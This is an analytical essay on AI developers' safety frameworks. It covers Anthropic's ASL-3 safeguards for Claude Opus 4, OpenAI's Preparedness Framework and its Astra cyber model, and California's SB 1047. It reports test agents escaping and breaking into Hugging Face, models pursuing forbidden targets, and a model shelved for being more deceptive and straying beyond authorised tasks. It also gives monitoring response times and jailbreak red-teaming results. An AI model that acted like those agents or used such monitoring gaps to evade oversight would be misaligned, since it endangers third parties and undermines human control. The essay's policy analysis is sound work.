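The other evidence was mixed. Expert red-teamers saw substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, according to system card passages in The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*. But both new models made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers from succeeding. Opus 4 also could not reliably complete the short computational biology tasks, even with specialist tools.

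Anthropic gave most weight to the differences between models. Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the substitute tasks, including virus acquisition, and it was better at using tools. Some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Sonnet 4 improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, the research group Epoch AI asked whether this was enough to justify ASL-3 and quoted Anthropic's description of the decision as "precautionary and provisional". The policy required ASL-3 unless the tests established that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold, and mixed results couldn't establish that. Anthropic continued testing after the release and kept open the option of returning Opus 4 to ASL-2.

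Anthropic could easily take this precaution because it had prepared for it. A company with nothing ready would have had a strong incentive to interpret the same ambiguous results as reassuring.

### The safeguards themselves

The main deployment safeguard was a set of classifiers, themselves language models, that blocked a narrow range of harmful information in real time. To train them, Anthropic wrote a document that sorted uses of its models into three groups: prohibited uses, uses that might be legitimate but bear on weapons, and plainly permissible uses. It then generated examples of each. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although CBRN-3 also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic was still considering whether to extend their coverage.

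Anthropic focused the classifiers on stopping universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a system's safeguards across many dangerous questions, rather than on hiding every dangerous fact. Experts had told Anthropic that making such weapons takes a long time, demands skill and often goes wrong, so the model would be most dangerous as an adviser whom someone could consult repeatedly.

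Further safeguards dealt with whatever the classifiers missed. Slower but more accurate monitors reviewed conversations afterwards. Contractors watched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. A bug bounty paid outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, depending on how well it worked and on how many questions. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) calculates that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours to earn the top payment would make $520 an hour. When someone found a jailbreak, Anthropic could retrain the classifiers on many variations of it. Organisations with a legitimate need, such as research groups whose work the classifiers would block, could apply for an exemption.

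Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Anyone who needed access to the model weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. Company devices blocked unapproved software. Changes to the most sensitive code needed extra review.

The control Anthropic considered most experimental was a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It works because the weights are so large. If they filled a terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second, to use invented numbers, a thief who had already broken in would need more than eleven days to copy them, and the unusual traffic might reveal the theft long before that. RAND lists a hardware version of this limit among its SL4 measures.

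Anthropic called its data limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until undetected theft became very difficult. Its list of remaining work included "reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so at least some had gaps at launch. It narrowly met the staffing expectation, with 5.2% of employees in security or closely related roles.

### The argument for the safeguards

Anthropic still had to show that these measures met its deployment standard, and it argued that they did in its safeguards report. It first acknowledged that the standard's phrase "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" has several reasonable meanings, including some that would require it to guard against every path to harm or make its safeguards infallible. It rejected these as disproportionate and took the phrase to mean that it must find the most likely paths by which AI could help someone obtain a weapon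 and place significant obstacles along them.

This reading is defensible, since no classifier is perfect. But it is also much easier to satisfy than the alternatives, and Anthropic settled on it when it had a model to release. Writing a standard in advance is meant to settle such questions before anyone has a product at stake.

The argument then depends on the assumptions that an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months and wants the kind of weapon that the classifiers cover. Experts whom Anthropic consulted thought these assumptions captured most of the risk. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards would provide less assurance if an attacker could get a good plan in one short session and carry it out alone.

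The best evidence came from people who tried to break the system. In a public challenge, 339 testers got past the classifiers on a first question about chemical weapons, but only four managed all eight questions. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and at least 33 hours each. In an earlier study with 405 invited testers and over 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak that drew out as much detail as an unguarded model would give. But both tests used earlier classifiers. Anthropic made the deployed ones smaller, to save computing, and tuned them to block fewer innocent requests. It warned that they might be easier to beat.

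In Anthropic's automated tests, the newer classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 disguised versions of harmful biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from an earlier bounty programme, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of attack. These results are reassuring about known methods of attack, but such tests can't include new ones.

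Anthropic also tested how much a jailbreak would help a novice. It divided 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience into three groups of eight and asked them to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. The first group had only internet search, the second had a model without safeguards, and the third had a model with safeguards and a jailbreak developed by an expert. The second group did significantly better than the others. The third group's results showed no statistically significant difference from the first group's, even though Anthropic gave the third group an extra day because of technical problems.

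The trial supports Anthropic's view that jailbreaks often make a model less capable. But a trial with eight people in a group will usually miss an effect smaller than about one and a half standard deviations, a very large threshold, so the jailbreak could have helped a fair amount without showing up in the results. Anthropic cautioned against applying the result to every jailbreak.

From this evidence, Anthropic estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or up to 73 days a year. The estimate is reassuring only if one accepts the assumption that attackers need help for months, since frequent interruptions would then hamper them badly. It is rather alarming if a few days with a working jailbreak are enough.

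Anthropic also considered six other routes, such as buying a secret jailbreak, abusing a trusted user's exemption or stealing the weights. It judged each unlikely or very challenging for most attackers, largely on qualitative grounds. It published the report with redactions and kept its detailed threat models private because they might help an attacker. Outsiders could follow the argument but not check its most important premises. The decision belonged to the same two executives who had decided which tier the model was in.

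In terms of the earlier formulas, the ASL-3 standards depended less on *q* (the list written in advance) than on *a* (the developer's own choice of safeguards) and *r* (the reviewer). The reviewers who could stop the release worked for Anthropic or sat on its board. Still, the ladder set a deadline for Anthropic to have an argument and specified the capability it had to address, which an open argument might not have done.

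### A late change on insiders

On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. In version 2.1, Anthropic had promised to deal with most insider risk, excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", a small class of employees who might be acting for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated" insiders and all state-compromised ones.

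Anthropic classed insiders as "sophisticated", regardless of skill, if they had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Only "basic" insiders, who met neither condition, stayed in scope. So the standard no longer required protection against the employees best placed to steal the weights. RAND's SL3, by contrast, does cover insiders.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for each threshold that requires ASL-3 security. At CBRN-3, the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak is more likely to lead to this than theft is, and the few employees capable of theft hardly change the risk. At AI R&D-4, the main worry is that an AI system will sabotage the company from within, which would not require theft.

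The argument about numbers is partly right. Few engineers would want to arm a terrorist, and the rule requiring a second person's approval still constrained those who did. But a single thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded model. Anthropic considered this route in its safeguards report and called it unlikely, partly because the weights are so hard to steal, though stealing them is easier for someone who already has access.

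The timing raises a different objection, that Anthropic relaxed the requirement just before it had to meet it. Anthropic recorded the change publicly and called it minor, but an outsider cannot tell from its activation report whether its controls would have met the earlier wording. Even if they would have, a requirement that its author can relax in the week before it applies gives the public little protection. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, drew a broader conclusion in *AISN 56 Google Releases Veo 3* (2025), presenting Opus 4 as a demonstration of "the danger of relying on voluntary governance".

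Critics also objected that Anthropic had not publicly defined the next level, ASL-4. The publication Obsolete noted, in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to do so by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic was now treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model and had ruled out the need for ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision.

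The objection is only partly right. Version 2.1 had defined CBRN-4, the capability threshold that would require ASL-4 safeguards, so Anthropic could test Opus 4 against it, but Anthropic had not yet written those safeguards. If Opus 4 had been more capable than expected, Anthropic would have had to write the standard and meet it at the same time, which setting safeguards for each tier in advance is meant to prevent.

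### Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and the AI research threshold

The next threshold that became hard to assess was AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. For a while, Anthropic could rule it out by showing that a model had not reached an easier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Tasks of that length are fairly easy to set and mark. Once a model can do them, however, the checkpoint can no longer rule out the threshold, and someone has to decide whether the model could do the researcher's whole job.

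Whether a model can "fully automate" a junior researcher's work is a much vaguer question. A junior researcher has to choose what to try next, notice when a result looks wrong and keep a project going for months, and no short test covers all of this. A model may do some parts of the job better than any person and others badly. People who agree on everything a model did may still disagree about whether it passes. Anthropic's own researchers are best able to judge because they know the work, but they are hardly neutral.

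Anthropic determined in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had reported the same difficulty when it released Claude Opus 4.5.

Anthropic had dealt with doubt about biological weapons by applying the higher tier's safeguards. Doing the same for AI R&D-4 would have changed less. Crossing that threshold required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had introduced with Opus 4, and an affirmative case that identified the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them. Anthropic was therefore mainly missing the risk argument. At the launch of Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later, clearly more capable frontier model, so that it would not have to rely only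 on its judgement about the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote the whole policy around risk reports.

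## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework when a model reached its top tier

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had not yet written the safeguards for the top tier of its Preparedness Framework, but its model Astra had already reached that tier. OpenAI had promised that if this happened, it would stop development until it had decided what the safeguards should be. Anthropic had also not yet written the safeguards for its next tier when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but Opus 4 had not reached that tier.

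### High and Critical

OpenAI made the promise in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy it first published in December 2023. The policy covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could cause such harm and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it brings a new kind of danger.

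| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in making known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal |
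| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI must secure a High model during development and have safeguards against misuse of its biological or cyber abilities before releasing it. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. This matters most for cybersecurity, because a model that can break out of its test environment is dangerous even before release.

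To find out which threshold a model has reached, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version that almost never refuses a request. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The panel weighs all the evidence together rather than relying on a test score alone. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for slower work, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.

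For a High model, staff also write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the model could lead to severe harm, match each one with safeguards, present evidence of how well those safeguards work, and assess the remaining risk. The advisory group then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase OpenAI does not define numerically.

The only safeguards OpenAI fixed in advance for High models are security controls. They include multi-factor authentication, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, staff on call around the clock and regular outside audits. An inspector could check most of these, but they are what one would expect of any large technology company. OpenAI did not tie them to a RAND security level.

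OpenAI lists other safeguards only as examples. Against misuse, it can rely on one or more of three claims: that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. It suggests evidence for each, such as how long staff take to fix a newly discovered jailbreak, but does not specify what results would be good enough. The High tier therefore combines a short fixed list for security with an open risk argument for almost everything else.

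The advisory group reviews that argument but cannot block a release. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and makes the final decision, with or without their advice. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. In the earlier formulas, *r* depends on people the developer chose and on a board that may intervene.

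OpenAI can also lower its requirements if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stricter than the other company's, which requires little if that company's safeguards are weak. Separately, whenever the advisory group judges safeguards, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The requirements to give public notice and keep stricter safeguards than the other company do not apply to that judgment. OpenAI did not invoke the clause on lowering requirements in its announcements about Astra.

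### A promise in place of a list

For all three abilities, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" at Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework also requires safeguards to sufficiently minimise the risk during development. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

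Under the 2023 version, OpenAI scored each model's risk after safeguards and could continue developing only models that scored "high" or below. To continue developing a critical model, it had to show that its safeguards had reduced the risk to that level. Under the 2025 wording, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified a standard, and the company relies on the separate requirement to ensure that the safeguards work.

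A promise to halt is a reasonable substitute for a list of safeguards that nobody can write yet. OpenAI doesn't have to predict which safeguards a future model will need, only to accept a costly delay if it hasn't worked them out in time. A company can avoid that delay by specifying the safeguards early, which is presumably the intention. But it can also do so by deciding that no model has reached Critical, and Coglianese and Lazer's analysis suggests that firms look less hard for hazards that would be expensive to find.

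### Had a model reached Critical in July?

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and California later sued OpenAI over it. Some outsiders argued that OpenAI therefore already had a Critical model. Their argument fits the second half of the cyber threshold fairly well, since the agents were working towards a general goal and attacked a real company without anyone directing the attack.

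OpenAI had rated its models up to then, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, and the framework's wording also allows that rating here. A High model can attack "reasonably hardened" targets and a Critical one "hardened" targets, but OpenAI defined neither term, so it is unclear which describes Hugging Face. OpenAI also did not explain how new a strategy must be to count as novel, or whether an attack that nobody asked for counts as one carried out from a high-level goal. The first half of the threshold is harder to meet because it concerns many critical systems, and one break-in cannot show that a model can attack many. Two careful people could therefore disagree about whether a model is High or Critical, and only a Critical rating would call for OpenAI to halt.

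The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* adds that OpenAI's test agents escaped at least three times in three weeks, with safeguards deliberately lowered. The lowered safeguards make the escapes less worrying as evidence about OpenAI's released products, but are not a reason to withhold a Critical rating, because OpenAI tries to measure what a model can do when it does not refuse.

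OpenAI had also not been monitoring the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. OpenAI misjudged the model's ability and so left out a safeguard it already knew how to build, which is the error labeled *s* in the earlier formulas.

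There was also some doubt about who was making these judgements. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

### August: a possible Critical model

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Staff had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

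OpenAI introduced stricter controls for its more capable models, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection of the weights. It then paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presents the slowdown as required by the framework, and as possibly the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily.

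Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed larger interruptions. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many other jobs had to wait until staff moved them into more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work.

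OpenAI designed the new environments so that one compromised program could not by itself reach the internet or other internal networks. Its monitoring had concentrated on models in use inside the company and on its main training runs, and had not covered every run that gave a model tools. OpenAI now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol used tools. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools for any purpose.

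The monitoring starts with classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which review the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, the system pages three teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A capable agent might therefore have about an hour before anyone stops it, which is why the isolation also matters.

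OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. That is less than 20% of all OpenAI's computing. A company that monitored half of its work, for example, would add about 10% to its total. The expense is still considerable, and a rival without such a rule could spend the same money on making its model more capable.

### The declaration of 1 September

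OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had met the Critical threshold, the first model to receive that rating from the company. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in one piece of browser software that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. In separate work with experts, it took over a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

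The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI described successes against only a few. It could have cited the word "many" to argue for a High rating, but it interpreted its own rule cautiously.

In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm and that it could release the model. It considered two dangers:

- Someone might use Astra to attack others. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI applied stricter limits to accounts that looked risky, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities.
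- Astra might attack someone without being told to. OpenAI built a simulated test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in, and added tempting targets that the model was not supposed to touch. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for them in 56% of the tests. Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitors that can stop the released model in the middle of a task.

The improvement over Sol is large, but OpenAI did not explain why 91.5% was enough. About one attempt in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, and the case for release depends on the other layers stopping enough of those. A new round of red-teaming was still under way, and OpenAI left the details for a report it would publish with the model. The zero in the second test is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong, and it had trained Astra with particular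 attention to respecting restrictions. The result therefore does not rule out mistakes of a different kind.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

The order of events matters here.

| 2026 | OpenAI's finding on Astra | What it stopped or held back | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | None yet | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models, including some of Astra's | Some research, once it met new controls |
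| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Astra work that did not meet stricter controls | Astra work that did |
| 18 August | May be Critical | The largest planned run and many other jobs | Smaller-scale training and tests |
| 28 August | No new finding | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run, which restarted |
| 1 September | Critical | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run and preparations for release |

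Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) links the pause to the framework, which it describes as a commitment to pause development at Critical. It was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. But the pause is limited evidence that OpenAI kept its commitment, because it may have begun before anyone there suspected that Astra was Critical. In September, OpenAI said the pause came after the Hugging Face incident and that it used the time to harden its training systems. In August, however, it had made the link to the incident less clear by telling reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

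The longer hold on the large run fits the promise better, since that run was for future versions of Astra. On a strict reading, this still looks bad, because OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model. Some development never stopped, and OpenAI restarted the large run, its biggest, four days before declaring Astra Critical.

OpenAI can fairly answer that the halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and that until 1 September it had said only that Astra might have. Even for a Critical model, the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified its standards, and the company reports that it put the new safety and security requirements in place before restarting the run. The framework does not require it to publish those standards before development resumes. A complete halt would also hinder efforts to make a model safer, because training a model to respect restrictions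 is itself development.

The strength of this answer depends on what "cannot rule out" should mean. Anthropic's 2025 policy required precautionary activation in such cases, but OpenAI wrote no such rule for its halt. For models that it *expects* to reach Critical, OpenAI requires additional safeguards during development but does not say that work must stop. Astra may have improved during August, but the abilities that OpenAI described on 1 September probably did not all emerge in the few days before. If Astra was already Critical on 7 August, OpenAI continued some of its development while still working out the standards, since on 18 August it described requirements that it had defined "over the subsequent weeks" after the break-in and had only started to implement.

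By OpenAI's account, it set the standards after deciding to continue smaller work but before deciding to restart the large run. Outsiders cannot check this, because OpenAI published its fullest description of what Critical models need on 1 September, after the run had restarted. That description mostly lists outcomes, such as preventing malicious users from developing new attacks and rapidly containing a model that misbehaves. OpenAI said it had also raised its requirements for evidence of alignment, but it did not give the figures.

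OpenAI also controlled when the strictest duty began. If a halt starts when a developer declares a model Critical, and the developer can finish its safeguards before declaring, the halt may never delay it. OpenAI did accept real delays, so its promise was not empty, but it decided how long those delays lasted.

Critics were more concerned with what had not changed. OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observes that neither was stopping. Anthropic responded that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause. The Next Web doubted whether the slowdown would survive commercial pressure, and by 5 September OpenAI had released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

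### Arguments before training

By then, OpenAI had decided that the framework was no longer adequate. In August it called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework, and Constantin reports that OpenAI thought the policy no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI (2026) had still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with laws in California and the EU.

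OpenAI then moved towards risk arguments. On 14 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had begun to prepare safety cases before major runs of reinforcement learning and that other companies should do the same, according to Li's *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Two weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed a more modest requirement, that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unplanned behaviour.

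This is closer to a single trigger than to fixed safeguards for each tier. A risk argument would be due whenever a frontier training run started or continued, whether or not tests had placed the model in a particular tier. This avoids the problem of August, when so much depended on when OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical. The argument would also come earlier. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers for using safety cases mainly to judge finished models, and a case that staff must write before training could still change how they train.

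Before a run, the developer has to argue about a model that does not exist yet. Tests of the previous version help only if the next one behaves similarly, and OpenAI soon had reason to doubt that it would. On the day OpenAI published the guidelines, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date.

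OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is the best evidence that its internal review can stop a product. The capability threshold seems to have had little to do with the decision. OpenAI had already released one Critical model, so a Critical rating would not have kept the next one off the market. OpenAI shelved the model because it judged the evidence of good behaviour too weak. This supports open risk arguments, though the outcome depended on OpenAI's staff being willing to reject their own model.

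OpenAI became more specific in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk* it set out its safeguards by stage of work: research, use inside the company, and release to the public. It also wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun gives some of the details in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI trains its models in environments with no internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. (The 30-minute targets of August measure something else, the time that people and monitors take to notice a problem and decide about it.)

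An auditor could test whether a model's output stops within 35 seconds. The Critical tier lacked testable requirements like these when Astra reached it. Experience with a dangerous model evidently helped OpenAI write them. But it published them as an account of its practice eleven weeks after declaring Astra Critical, too late for anyone to hold the company to them when it decided to continue.

### Shared thresholds

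On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed extending successive thresholds to the whole industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold.

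The proposal addresses a weakness of OpenAI's position in August. A company that pauses alone bears all the losses and may fall behind. If its rivals have to stop at the same point, the company loses less by stopping and has less reason to put off admitting that a model has reached the threshold. Shared rules would also make it harder for a company to justify its own carelessness by pointing to a rival's.

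OpenAI suggests perplexity as one measure of when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the tokens that actually come next in a passage of *N* tokens the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub>, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>) / *N*)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5, so lower is better.

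A perplexity threshold is more direct than one based on training compute, because perplexity measures something the model can do. It would also register a better training method that used no extra compute, and it takes little compute to calculate. But developers would have to agree on the text, keep it out of their training data, and correct for differences in how their models divide text into tokens. More fundamentally, reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A perplexity threshold alone might therefore miss the kind of progress that made OpenAI pause. OpenAI would use other tests alongside it, which brings back the judgements about capability that a simple number was supposed to reduce.

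The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the proposal. OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to show to pass it. The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes, in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

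That claim is too strong if someone independent can reject a developer's demonstration, but hard to dispute otherwise. The Critical tier at least had a threshold when Astra reached it, whereas the shared version so far has neither a threshold nor a safeguard standard. A new standards body might supply both. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch one by early 2027, but they plan to do so without government oversight, so they would still be setting the terms for themselves.

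OpenAI wrote in September that it was working on a framework to codify its new practices. It appeared not to have published one by early December. The April 2025 version was apparently still in force, and its entry for Critical cyber models contained no safeguard standard.

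## Single-trigger laws in California and New York

OpenAI wrote its own Preparedness Framework and could rewrite it at any time. In 2024 California legislators tried to make documents of this kind legally binding. Their bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of very large models to write and follow a safety plan, and a court could have found the plan inadequate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, which also requires developers to write and follow a plan but gives nobody the job of deciding whether the plan is adequate.

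### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) at the end of August 2024. The bill covered a model if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The developer calculated the cost itself. This calculation didn't depend on what the model would be able to do, which the developer couldn't yet know because its duties began before training.

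Section 22603(a) listed what a developer had to do before it started training:

- Protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by well-resourced attackers such as state hacking groups.
- Build the means for a prompt full shutdown, which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control.
- Write a safety and security protocol, put it into practice, and publish it with any necessary redactions. The Attorney General could ask for the full text.
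- Put senior staff in charge of making everyone follow the protocol, and review it every year.

Section 22603(b) applied before anyone used the model for anything except training and evaluation. This included the developer's own engineers, so a company could not put a dangerous model to work internally while it decided about a release. The developer had to:

- Assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.
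- Keep records of the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.
- Take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place.
- Take reasonable care to ensure, as far as possible, that people could trace the model's actions back to it.

Under section 22603(c), the developer then could not use or release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

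Legislators left the developer to choose all the tests, capability thresholds and safeguards. The developer wrote these into the protocol, along with the conditions under which it would shut the model down. It could have written its own set of capability tiers with fixed safeguards, copied Anthropic's, or used a different design.

The developer still had to state its requirements objectively, and in enough detail that a third party could "readily ascertain" whether it had followed them. In effect, each developer would have written a fixed standard for itself, and checking compliance with it would have been fairly routine.

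A developer could follow its protocol and still break the law, because the protocol's protections also had to satisfy a duty of reasonable care. Reasonable care, an old concept from negligence law, is roughly the care a sensible person would take in the same position, given how likely and serious the harm is and what it would cost to prevent. "Unreasonable risk" works in much the same way. Neither phrase sets a numerical threshold, so courts would have decided case by case what each required.

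The legislature gave courts four factors to consider, none of them conclusive: the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The comparison could have made most developers look careless if one company had an unusually good protocol, or made a weak protocol look normal if every developer's was weak.

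SB 1047 did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, unless the only other sources were covered models. A developer therefore could not have defended a dangerous model by pointing out that a rival's covered model gave the same help. Anthropic's and OpenAI's own policies both leave some room for that defence.

### Who would have judged the argument

From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and show the auditor unredacted material. The auditor would have reported on compliance with all of section 22603, which includes the duty of reasonable care. Read literally, the section required auditors to judge whether the safeguards were adequate, which is much harder than checking that staff had followed the protocol. State regulations would have determined how thorough the audits had to be, but they were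 not due until January 2027, a year after the audits started. The developer would also have been the auditor's client, and Coglianese and Lazer expect that arrangement to make auditors more lenient.

A senior officer would have had to sign a statement to the Attorney General within 30 days of the model's first use or release, and every year after that. The statement would have had to assess the risk that following the protocol might not be enough to prevent critical harm. This is a good requirement because it makes the developer write down the weakest part of its own argument and has a named person vouch for the assessment.

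But the statement came after the release, and no official had to approve a model first, so a developer with a poor argument could go ahead until the Attorney General sued. The Attorney General could seek a court order over any violation, but fines under section 22603 were available only if a violation had caused injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Since a covered model had to cost more than $100 million, those maximums would have been at least about $10 million and $30 million.

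The narrow scope for fines is partly due to Anthropic. In a July 2024 letter, the company offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It opposed letting the state prescribe safety measures and enforce them before any harm had happened, because developers were still working out good practice. It preferred to hold companies liable for catastrophes they caused, and to let the quality of a company's protocol affect how much blame it bore. Legislators adopted much of this in August, and Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

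Anthropic was then bound by its own detailed ASL-3 lists, but it could reasonably ask the state not to write similar lists into law, because a company can revise its own list within weeks, as Anthropic did three months later, while a legislature may take years. The alternative was liability after the event, which deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and the harms covered by the bill could easily exceed that.

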